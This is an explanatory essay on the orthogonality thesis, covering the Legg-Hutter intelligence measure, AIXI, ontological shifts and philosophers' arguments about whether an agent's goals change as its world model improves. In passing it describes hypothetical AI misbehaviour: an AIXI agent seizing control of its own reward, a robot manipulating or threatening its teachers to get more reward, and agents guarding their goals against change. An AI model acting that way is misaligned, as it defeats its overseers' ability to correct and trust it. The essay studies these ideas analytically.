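# Does the dependence of goals on an agent's world model undermine the separation of capability from values?

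## What does separating capability from values mean?

The separation of capability from values is the idea, in AI, that how well an agent achieves goals is independent of which goals it has. Capability here means success at achieving goals across many situations, which most authors call "intelligence". If the idea is right, an observer who knows that a machine is highly capable still knows very little about what it will try to do, and nobody can rely on a superhuman system to behave well just because it is intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the idea its usual form and its name, the orthogonality thesis.

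One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that an agent's goals depend on how the agent understands the world. Assessing this objection requires some vocabulary and a clear statement of the thesis, since people who argue about "orthogonality" often have different versions in mind.

### An agent in three parts

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) counts as an agent any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. Route-planning software in a car is a simple example whose parts are easy to tell apart. It has a map with estimates of the driving time and fuel use for each stretch of road. The map is its world model, an internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which the software uses to predict the results of taking each route. It has a setting, "fastest" or "least fuel", which works as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each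 possible outcome, with higher numbers for preferred ones. It also has a planner, a search procedure that compares possible routes and returns the one with the highest number.

Suppose the motorway takes 40 minutes and 3 litres of petrol, and the back road takes 55 minutes and 2 litres. The software picks the motorway when set to "fastest" and the back road when set to "least fuel", using the same map and search. Better traffic data or a quicker search would improve its choices under either setting. Values and capability are about as separate as they can be here, because the values are in the setting and the capability is in the other components.

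The software may also steer the car towards a particular roundabout, but only because the roundabout is on the best route. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. The debate about orthogonality concerns only final goals.

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that the separation is trivially true for an AI with this design, since a programmer could swap in any utility function. It is much less obvious that the separation holds for neural networks, programs produced by simulated evolution, and human beings, which have no separate utility function to replace. They can still have goals under Armstrong's looser test, by which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among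 its goals.

### Bostrom's thesis and its narrower versions

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argues that, in principle, an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He imagines a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

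Bostrom could accept that such a machine is irrational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom grants that the man may be irrational, but he could still plan impeccably. The same reply applies to morality. Even if there are objective moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever other faculty is needed to grasp them.

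Bostrom cautions that a very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold complicated motivations. A motivation may also have to connect with an agent's decision-making to belong to the agent at all, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Both caveats limit how elaborate an unintelligent agent's goals can be, but neither rules out a highly intelligent agent with silly goals. Bostrom adds that a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. He also says in a footnote that he is claiming logical possibility. It might still be very hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

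Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient, for example, would probably never have become intelligent. Other goals are too unwieldy for an agent to function on any reasonable scale, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check each time. Armstrong excludes both kinds, and he also leaves out agents of low intelligence because anyone can always make an agent stupider. His narrower version is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

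Armstrong argues for this mainly by spelling out what denying it would commit someone to. The denier must hold that for some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could exist, and therefore that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to design one would fail. That sounds implausible, which shifts the burden of proof to the denier but doesn't prove the claim. For agents that people could build, Armstrong claims only that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

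*Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article edited by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, splits the thesis into a weak and a strong form. In its example, aliens credibly offer people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, and people have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. According to the weak form, since the problem is tractable, some possible agent would work on it unpaid because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, because wanting a goal adds no difficulty beyond the computational difficulty of achieving it. The strong form would be false if, for example, an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only by being unable to notice how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it less intelligent in a way that being well paid would not make a human.

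The tractability proviso excludes impossible projects, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. For each tractable goal, Yudkowsky's thesis requires only that some agent design can pursue it, not that every design can. For example, AIXI-tl, a computable relative of an idealised reward-maximising agent called AIXI, can only have goals that are functions of its own sensory data, and nobody could easily modify it to pursue large diamonds in the outside world.

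### Four claims

These versions, and the looser talk around them, contain four claims that people often run together.

- **(a)** A definition of intelligence need not mention values.
- **(b)** For any goal, a capable agent with that goal can exist.
- **(c)** No goal is harder to combine with capability than another.
- **(d)** One agent's goal stays the same as its capability grows.

As noted above, claim (b) is subject to Armstrong's exclusions, and claim (c) leaves aside any difficulty in achieving the goal itself.

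Claim (a) is about the choice of a concept. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, observes that the orthogonality thesis presupposes an instrumental notion of intelligence, the ability to attain arbitrary goals, and that this ability places no constraint on what the goals are. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) extends the point to artificial general intelligence, describing it as a pure capability claim on most working definitions. Formal measures can also be about capability alone. The Legg–Hutter measure, for example, scores an agent by the reward it collects across many environments. But a definition cannot show which combinations of capability and values exist. Height is defined without reference to blood group, but we would still need a survey to find out whether every blood group includes people of every height.

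Claim (b) is Armstrong's thesis and Yudkowsky's weak form, and (c) is roughly Yudkowsky's strong form. The two are easy to confuse. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes orthogonality as the absence of any intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals, which sounds like (c) or something stronger. It then explains that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goals, and (b) is enough to support that.

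Some critics accept (b) but dispute (c). The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* distinguishes what is logically possible from what tends to survive. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that involve intelligence, keeping options open and expanding the world model have a systematic advantage over goals that don't. That could be true even if paperclip maximisers are possible but tend to lose. It counts against (c) only if we also assume that capable agents have to come through such a competition.

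Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that large language models absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training text, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. In his view, an intelligence whose values were separate from its knowledge would face so many possible outcomes that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function over them. If he is right, this counts against (b) as well as (c), because the separated agent could not cope with the real world at all. A partial answer is that people hired by Yudkowsky's aliens could make paperclips without evaluating every possible outcome, so the task itself does not seem to require it. Heylighen could reply that those people rely on their human values to decide what to focus on.

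Claim (d) is different because it concerns the history of a single agent. A town could have people of every age holding every opinion, even if each person's opinions changed as they got older. Similarly, (b) could be true of the whole range of possible agents even if each actual agent's goals drifted as it became more capable. Armstrong recognizes this and declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", a sense that he thinks could be hard even to define.

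A separate argument, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, supports (d). An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a Gandhi who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then commit murders and does not want that to happen. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others will trust its promises, or delete part of its utility function because that part is unlikely ever to be useful enough to justify the storage space it takes up.

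Yudkowsky also holds that (c) depends on (d). He says that if an agent with some goal turned out to have special difficulty ensuring that it keeps pursuing that goal, this would count against orthogonality, and a defender could not dismiss it as a separate engineering problem.

### When the world model changes

An agent's ontology is the set of entities, states and properties that its world model can represent. For the route planner, these are roads, junctions, minutes and litres of fuel. Most of what the software learns can be described in those terms, such as that a flood has closed a bridge or that the back road takes 2.2 litres instead of 2. Learning these facts updates the world model, but the utility function still applies without any change.

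Now suppose the car is a plug-in hybrid, with a battery as well as a petrol tank, but the software's model includes only the tank. Its predictions are poor, because petrol consumption on the same road varies with the state of the battery. An update replaces the model with one that includes both, and the predictions improve. In the new model, the back road takes 2 litres of petrol and 12 kilowatt-hours from the battery, while the motorway takes 3 litres and almost no charge. The back road still uses less petrol, but a litre of petrol holds roughly 9 kilowatt-hours, so the motorway uses less energy in total, about 27 kilowatt-hours against 30. The "least fuel" setting was defined when petrol was the only thing the car consumed in the model, and it doesn't determine which of the two quantities the software should track now.

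That is an ontological shift. It changes the ontology itself, whereas ordinary learning changes beliefs about facts stated within the ontology. De Blanc similarly distinguishes an agent's uncertainty about which state the world is in, within a model, from its uncertainty about which model is correct. He suggests that one might want to remove this distinction by giving the agent a single model and assigning utilities to only some of the model's states, so the distinction may be less firm than the hybrid car example suggests. But he has little doubt that ontological shifts matter, because an agent with a fixed ontology "is not a very powerful agent".

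The objection is that an agent's final goal has to be expressed in the concepts of its own world model, and becoming more capable often means replacing those concepts. Learning that makes the agent more capable can therefore change what its goal refers to, so capability and values may not vary independently.

It most directly challenges (d). As the route planner became better at predicting journeys, its goal became ambiguous. Goal-content integrity offers only limited protection. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows what it does, but an agent has good reason to accept a better theory of the world and may not know that the theory could change its goal.

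Claim (c) is harder to defend if some goals carry over to new ontologies more easily than others. An agent would then need to do extra work to keep a goal that carries over poorly, and Yudkowsky agrees that this sort of special difficulty would count against the thesis.

The threat to (b) is more remote. A programmer could give the updated route planner either reading of "fuel", and it would pursue either one equally well. The objection would threaten (b) only if some goals had no counterpart in any world model accurate enough for a highly capable agent. Armstrong's arguments do not rule this out, because in a footnote he sets aside the symbol grounding problem, the question of how an internal symbol comes to stand for something in the world. As for (a), anyone can still define intelligence without mentioning values, whatever happens to an agent's goals as it learns.

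Dung sets a demanding test for critics of orthogonality, who must show that having or learning certain abilities requires particular final goals. The objection from world models does not obviously meet this test, because an agent could lose its original goal while learning even if learning did not require it to have any particular goal.

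## How does a fixed-reward intelligence measure leave values out?

The Legg–Hutter measure is a precise example of claim (a), that a definition of intelligence need not mention values. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and extracted a common core, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this definition into an equation that applies to any machine. Armstrong used the same body of theory to argue for claim (b), that a capable agent could have more or less any goal. Whether that theory can support (b) depends on where the mathematics puts the goal.

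### A goal sent as a number

Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. So they require the agent to have a goal, and it must have some way of knowing what that goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but that would limit each agent to a single goal. A tester could explain the goal in words, as with people, but many agents have no language, and even dogs and cats don't understand explanations very well.

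Like animal trainers, Legg and Hutter solve this with rewards. They add a channel that carries a number, the reward, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

They write, "So in a sense its goal is fixed", but they don't see this as much of a limitation, because they place no restriction on what causes the reward. A trainer can use the same treats to get a dog to sit, fetch a ball or open a puzzle box. The dog's goal is always treats in a narrow sense, but in a broad sense it is whatever the trainer has chosen. They also note one drawback of the method, which is that when an animal does badly, the tester can't easily tell whether it failed at the task or never worked out what the task was.

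The resulting set-up is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, together called a percept, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

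Formally, an agent is a rule, written π, that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of percepts and actions. An environment is a rule, written μ, that gives the probability of each possible percept after any such history. Rewards come from μ and π specifies only behaviour, so no separate rule describes what the agent wants.

### From one environment to all of them

The first quantity in the formula is V(π, μ), the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Which of two agents scores higher can depend on when the adding stops. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads with 936 to about 900.

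The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, shrinking them by a fixed factor for each step of delay. But somebody has to choose the factor, and every choice gives a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1. Each environment then sets its own balance between early and late reward. The bound also keeps V finite and stops any environment from dominating the overall score just because its rewards are very large.

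Legg and Hutter next had to decide which environments to include. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves, for a version of the framework without chance, that no single environment can serve as a good measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter include every environment with bounded rewards whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones.

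Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. Choosing the simpler pattern is part of what people mean by intelligence, and the weights ensure that this choice succeeds on average.

The simplicity of an environment μ is measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference machine. The choice of machine can affect how agents rank. The weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional bit halves it. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. For example, it could have an intricate stream of observations but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

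Putting the pieces together gives the measure, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

An agent's intelligence, Υ, is its expected total reward in each admitted environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up over all of them. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition of intelligence that practical tests could approximate.

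### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 0.25, 0.125 and 0.03125. Agent A does perfectly in the simplest environment and badly in the others. Agent B is only decent in the simplest environment but copes with all three.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | A's weighted reward | B's reward | B's weighted reward |
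|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03125 |
| Total | | | 0.275 | | 0.28125 |

The broader agent scores only slightly higher. Without the 5-bit environment, A would have won by 0.275 to 0.25. Breadth raises the score, but an agent needs a lot of success in complex environments to make up for a weakness in a simple one.

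For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue is superb at chess but can do nothing else, and chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight. It scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program will get a little reward in almost every environment.

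### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. The measure is a descendant of that work, so it is no accident that AIXI comes top. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's rule for choosing an action on one line. With the indices left out, it is:

action = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

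The last part is a huge collection of world models. Each q is a program that might be generating AIXI's percepts, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. AIXI starts with every such program, gives the shorter ones more weight, and learns only by dropping programs whose output conflicts with what has happened so far.

The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs represent AIXI's planning. AIXI considers each action it could take now, averages over the percepts that might follow, considers each action it could take after those, and so on until its last step, m. The brackets contain the sum of rewards from the present step, k, to step m, and AIXI takes the action that maximizes the expected value of this sum.

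No program can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is a mathematical standard, not a buildable design. But researchers have built rough approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance. The same agent pursued reward in every game.

### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

Armstrong uses AIXI to argue that capable agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. For any goal whose achievement can be measured, such as making paperclips, we can set up a signal that gives reward when the goal is achieved. AIXI is the best possible maximiser of whichever reward signal it receives, up to a constant. So there is a theoretical agent that is extremely good at making paperclips, and another for every other measurable goal.

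Since AIXI cannot exist in our universe, Armstrong adds a second step. He imagines asking an AIXI-like "super-agent" to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goals. If the super-agent could succeed, then a capable real-world agent with those goals is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

In an earlier draft, which he posted online for comments, Armstrong wrote that AIXI and its computable relatives work for any *utility function*, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore seems "trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case. The first commenter replied that this was false, because AIXI as Hutter defines it can only maximise a reward that it receives through its senses, not a utility function over the contents of the outside world. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction and said he would see what he could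 rescue. In the published paper, the agents work for any *reward signal*, and the thesis only "seems true".

The difference matters for (b) because a utility function is part of an agent, while the reward signal in Legg and Hutter's framework is part of the environment.

### One goal, many tasks

If someone stops rewarding AIXI for paperclips and starts rewarding it for postage stamps, its behaviour will change as it learns what is now rewarded. But the rule by which it chooses actions, including the sum of rewards in brackets, stays exactly the same. Similarly, the dog will learn any number of tricks for the same treats. Changing the reward signal gives one agent a variety of tasks, whereas (b) requires a variety of agents with different final goals.

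Armstrong could reply that the difference is only verbal. AIXI with a paperclip reward makes paperclips from a wide range of starting positions, so paperclips look like its goal by his loose test.

But the test has a different result if AIXI can gain control of the reward itself from some of the starting positions. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could simply give itself the maximum all the time, and they compare this to a human taking drugs. Hutter imagines an AIXI robot whose teachers supply some of its reward, and says it might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more. In such positions AIXI would give up on paperclips as soon as it found an easier source of reward, whereas an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would keep making them.

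Legg and Hutter knew that the environment was an odd place to put the goal. In discussing objections to their framework, they observe that reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and that in humans this interpretation is internal, as with the pain of touching something hot. They say it would be more accurate to separate the goal system, which issues rewards based on the environment's state, from both the agent and the environment. They include the goal system in the environment because that is sufficient for their purposes. This simplification is reasonable for a measure of performance, but it moves what we would naturally call the agent's values out of the agent.

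### A capable agent with a bad score

Suppose we add an agent C to the worked example. C predicts and plans at least as well as B, but it only wants to keep a green lamp lit. Each of the three environments has such a lamp, which is visible in the observations and unrelated to the reward. C ignores rewards and gets 0.1 in each environment by accident, so its total is about 0.04. Agent A's total is far higher, at 0.275, even though A got no reward in the 5-bit environment. Yet C may have understood that environment perfectly and kept the lamp lit throughout.

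If we changed the environments so that a lit lamp earned the reward, C's score would rise sharply, although C itself would be the same. The full measure includes environments like that, but it also includes a great many in which reward depends on something else. Across the full set, C can't score close to AIXI.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, get a cleaner result by extending the measure to include punishments, so that rewards range from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. They show how to choose a reference machine that gives each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, and therefore the same weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Its measured intelligence is therefore exactly 0, however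 good it is at other things.

Alexander and Hutter also define the "dual" of an agent, which behaves as the original would if it mistook punishments for rewards. The dual applies "that same ingenuity" to getting punished, and its score is the original's with the sign reversed. The dual of a brilliant agent is therefore deeply unintelligent by this measure. They accept that negative scores make perfect sense for a measure of the ability to extract reward, but they also consider using the absolute value instead. That would give the dual as much credit as the original, but an agent that ignores rewards would still score 0.

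These results depend on what an agent does, and an agent may seek reward without valuing it. A student who only wants a well-paid job may revise hard for an exam, so we can't tell from the mark whether the student loves the subject. An agent with some other final goal could do well in an environment where reward is useful for that goal. But it won't get a near-perfect Υ, because each environment in the sum is the agent's entire world while the interaction lasts. In many of these worlds reward leads to nothing else, so an agent that recognised this would have no reason to pursue reward unless it valued reward for its own sake.

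So the measure leaves values out by holding them constant. It scores every agent on how well it gets reward, so it treats an agent with a different goal as if it were trying to get reward and doing so badly. Υ still defines one kind of capability, and the existence of such a definition is enough for (a). But we cannot learn from a list of Υ scores whether capable agents with other goals are possible, because such an agent may have the same score as an incapable one.

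### A family of agents

The further step to (b) is to change the agent and leave the environment alone. In AIXI's rule, the sum of rewards appears in only one place, inside the brackets, so we can replace it with a utility function u that assigns a number to each possible history of percepts and actions. For agent C, u could be the number of steps at which the observation includes a lit green lamp. The candidate programs, their weights and the planning stay the same.

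Doing this for every suitable u produces a family of agents, one for each utility function, with identical abilities to learn and plan. No choice of u makes their world models worse at prediction. This is like changing the route planner's setting from "fastest" to "least fuel". The family supports (b) in a way that AIXI alone does not, because its members pursue different goals.

We cannot use Υ to say that the members are equally capable, though, because it would rank the member that wants reward first and the one that wants green lamps near the bottom. We would have to score each member by its own utility function u, perhaps as a fraction of the best score any agent could achieve on it. Every member would then get full marks, but only because we defined each one as the agent that does best by its own u.

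The family also has two limitations as evidence for (b). First, its members are no more buildable than AIXI, so Armstrong still needs his second step to reach agents that could exist. Second, that step is conditional. A real-world agent with a given goal is possible if the super-agent could design one. It is hard to see what would stop a designer with unlimited intelligence from designing an agent that pursues paperclips. But anyone who thinks some goal is incompatible with high intelligence in a physical agent will say the super-agent would fail for that goal, and the thought experiment gives them no independent reason to change their mind.

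The other limitation is that u, in this simple version, applies to percepts. The lamp agent wants to *see* a lit lamp, so a convincing picture of one would satisfy it equally well. Extending the construction to utility functions over the outside world is harder, partly because AIXI's candidate programs share no ontology in which to define such a function.

Armstrong also describes a theoretical agent that doesn't use rewards. He imagines a supercomputer "outside the universe", with unlimited computing power and a decent understanding of physics, which predicts what will happen. It advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has some measurable goal. The goal belongs to the agent inside, so we could swap that agent for one with a different goal without altering the supercomputer. This is in effect a family of agents that share an adviser, and it fits (b) better than AIXI does.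 But it assumes that the adviser's predictions are in terms the goal applies to. If the supercomputer predicts the positions of particles and the agent's goal is to make paperclips, someone still has to specify which arrangements of particles are paperclips.

AIXI never faces that problem. Its goal stays the same however often it changes its model of the world, because the reward is a number it reads directly from its percepts. An agent that wants paperclips receives no such number and has to use its world model to work out what counts as a paperclip. So neither AIXI nor the measure provides much evidence about claim (d), that an agent's goal stays the same as its capability grows.

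## Why would a goal depend on how the agent understands the world?

Several philosophers and AI researchers conclude that if an agent has to rely on its world model to tell what counts as a paperclip, its goal could change as it learns. They argue against the common view that a rational agent never changes its final goal, because changing it would not serve that goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this reasoning the finality argument and finds it in Bostrom, Yudkowsky and most others who write about the long-term risks of AI.

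### The finality argument

Totschnig gives the argument in two forms. One is Bostrom's goal-content integrity, the reasoning that leads Yudkowsky's Gandhi to refuse the pill. The other is that an agent could have a reason to change its final goal only if the change served a higher goal, and by definition no goal ranks above the final one.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent paperclip maximiser considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it still wants paperclips, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its present goal nearly always leads to more. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, but will look after a heap of 10^17 paperclips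 if it does. The maximiser then switches for the sake of the paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if a machine did this, its real goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them. He concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes stable final goals are possible.

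*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) raises a similar puzzle about whether a machine could learn its final goal. If the machine changes its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, because David Hume held that beliefs cannot influence a goal without relying on some other goal.

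In all these cases the agent is deciding whether to change its goal. The finality argument doesn't cover an agent that keeps its goal but comes to understand it differently.

### The objection in steps

The objection from world models can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent represents its final goal using the concepts of its world model.
2. Becoming more capable often means revising or replacing some of those concepts.
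3. A change in the concepts can change which outcomes satisfy the goal.
4. Therefore, an agent that becomes more capable may come to pursue different outcomes, even if it never decides to change its goal.

AIXI, which only pursues reward, is an exception to premise 1. Premise 2 is hard to deny for an agent that has to learn about an unfamiliar world. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3 and how often the possibility described in the conclusion actually occurs.

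### When is a paperclip not a paperclip?

Petersen asks whether a paperclip maximiser should count staples, C-clamps, a clip 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold paper, or a clip so flimsy that it would snap as soon as anyone used it. A programmer could answer some of these questions in advance, but there would always be more. Scanning a sample and programming the machine to make more things like it wouldn't help. The sample has a particular history and pattern of dust on its surface, and the machine would need a criterion for which similarities matter.

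Petersen's most important case is an object exactly like the paperclips on our desks, in a world where nobody will ever use it because the machine is turning all the paper and people into more such objects. Does it still count as a paperclip? If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, he says, the machine is much less of a threat.

Suppose there is enough steel for a billion clips but only enough paper to use 400 million. A machine that counts anything shaped like a clip will make a billion, while one that counts only usable clips will stop at 400 million unless it can get more paper. The second machine isn't obviously safe, since it might cover the continents with paper mills and keep people alive only to clip things together, but it has no reason to turn people into clips.

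Both machines could agree about how many objects there are, what shape they are and how much paper is left, and still disagree about what the word "paperclip" covers, so this case does not involve an ontological shift. Petersen's question shows that a goal in ordinary words leaves a lot open, but it doesn't show that learning about the world would settle the matter. Totschnig thinks the answer depends on difficult philosophical issues, chiefly what determines the meaning of a word. An agent that treated its goal as a description to interpret might change its mind about those issues, and then about what to count, but an agent whose goal was a program for measuring bits of wire would have no reason to consider them.

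Petersen has another reason for connecting goals with beliefs. He thinks a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal, because nobody could write out a complex goal in full, but Hume's dilemma seems to make that impossible. He responds with specificationism, the view that we sometimes reason about what to do by filling in goals that start out vague. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer over money. "Happiness" is too vague to guide anyone until they have worked out what it involves, so Scrooge did more than find a better means to something he had wanted all along.

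Petersen suggests that the standard for filling in a goal is coherence among everything the agent believes and wants, and that this standard is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, an agent that believes a certain material doesn't exist can't coherently aim to make paperclips from it. Goals also influence beliefs. If the agent thinks that lighter, stronger clips would serve its goal, it has a reason to study materials science. This makes the line between final goals and means less sharp than the finality argument requires, but it may not fully solve the problem. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) still calls it unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values.

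### Totschnig's argument from meaning

Totschnig treats Petersen's question as an example of a general pattern. An agent's goal is defined in terms of its understanding of the world, so an agent that learns from experience will probably come to understand the goal differently. Petersen suggested that a goal stated in exact technical terms might be an exception. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong, as phlogiston theory did.

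Totschnig also thinks supporters of the finality argument use "well-defined" in two senses. They say that a rational agent must have a well-defined goal, because otherwise it would do nothing or act arbitrarily. That is plausible if "well-defined" means definite enough to act on. But to guarantee that learning won't affect the goal, "well-defined" would have to mean perfectly definite and rigid, and he holds that no goal is like that.

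In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom allows that an AI might go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions and discover that its earlier ways of thinking about values were confused. He hopes that a single final value could guide the AI throughout, and that the AI would understand this value better as it learned. But he leaves open how to achieve this.

A defender of the finality argument can reply that the goal is nominally the same throughout, since the machine is still trying to maximise the number of paperclips, whatever it has learned about them. Totschnig answers that a nominally fixed goal gives people very little control. Humans have held many different worldviews, and a superhuman AI's might be stranger than any of them. If nobody can predict how the AI will understand the words of its goal, its behaviour is unpredictable too, and for all practical purposes, he says,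 the AI is determining its own goal.

That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to control an AI by wording its goal carefully. It is less effective against (d), the claim that an agent's goal stays the same as its capability grows, because an agent can act unpredictably without changing its goal. A detective who sets out to catch a murderer may end up arresting her own brother, which she would never have predicted, even though her goal stayed the same. Totschnig needs cases in which the agent's concept of the target changes, not just its beliefs about what falls under that concept. He also grants that the argument depends on how far an AI's understanding is likely to shift, and that any judgment about this is "inherently speculative".

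Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig from the perspective of computer science. She agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that cannot rethink its concept of a paperclip, but she isn't convinced that such a machine is impossible.

Dennis thinks that people use "goal" for two different things. In technical work on AI, an agent's goal is often a measurable quantity that it maximises. In ordinary speech a goal is more abstract, even when it is only to make paperclips. Bostrom's machine, as she understands it, has a rigid notion of a paperclip as a product with certain measurable qualities, so it wouldn't need to interpret anything. The gap between the two senses is much wider for a goal like serving humanity, because someone would have to express the good of humanity as a measurable quantity.

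Her distinction explains why Petersen's question seems pressing to some people and irrelevant to others. Measurability doesn't fully protect a goal from ontological shifts, though. In the hybrid car example, the route planner could still measure litres of petrol after the update, but that didn't settle whether the electricity in the battery should count as fuel.

Dennis also rejects the finality argument, though her reason concerns prediction rather than meaning. Even an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility has to predict the results using an imperfect model, since a perfect model of reality would be as complex as reality. The agent would never choose an action it believed would change its utility function, but it might choose one that did so unexpectedly. For example, it might install an update to speed up its planning and find that the update had overwritten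 its goal. Dennis adds that real systems may not be pure maximisers. Some settle for a good enough action when time is short, or prefer a safe action to a risky one with higher expected utility. Such systems might even change their utility functions deliberately.

But she doubts that an agent has to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An AI with the fixed goal of serving humanity might make paperclips until there were enough, then move on to something else. Many people would call that AI autonomous. If they saw only the paperclips, they might also think its final goal had changed when it moved on.

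### Totschnig's argument from validity

Totschnig has a second argument, which he considers incontrovertible. By a general AI he means one that understands the world in general, including its own constitution and history. He says such an AI would also understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only because it furthers some value or principle. He concludes that it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

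Philosophers disagree about where values come from. Totschnig considers four possible sources: the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution and its subjective will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever of these is correct.

Unlike the argument from meaning, this argument assumes that an agent will stop pursuing a goal once it sees that nothing justifies the goal. Suppose a father learns that he loves his children because evolution favoured parents who did, and he decides that no deeper principle requires him to. He will still get up when they cry at night. Totschnig could reply that the father still believes that his children matter, whatever he says about evolution. But Totschnig would then have to show that an AI could not pursue making paperclips without believing that they matter.

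Häggström makes a similar point about an AI whose only goal is to win games of Go. If it discovered that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments, its reaction would likely be, "Yes, but so what". He says a moral discovery could change its goal only if three contested views were all true: that there is an objectively true morality (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is (which he calls moral cognitivism), and that knowing it compels the agent to act on it (moral internalism).

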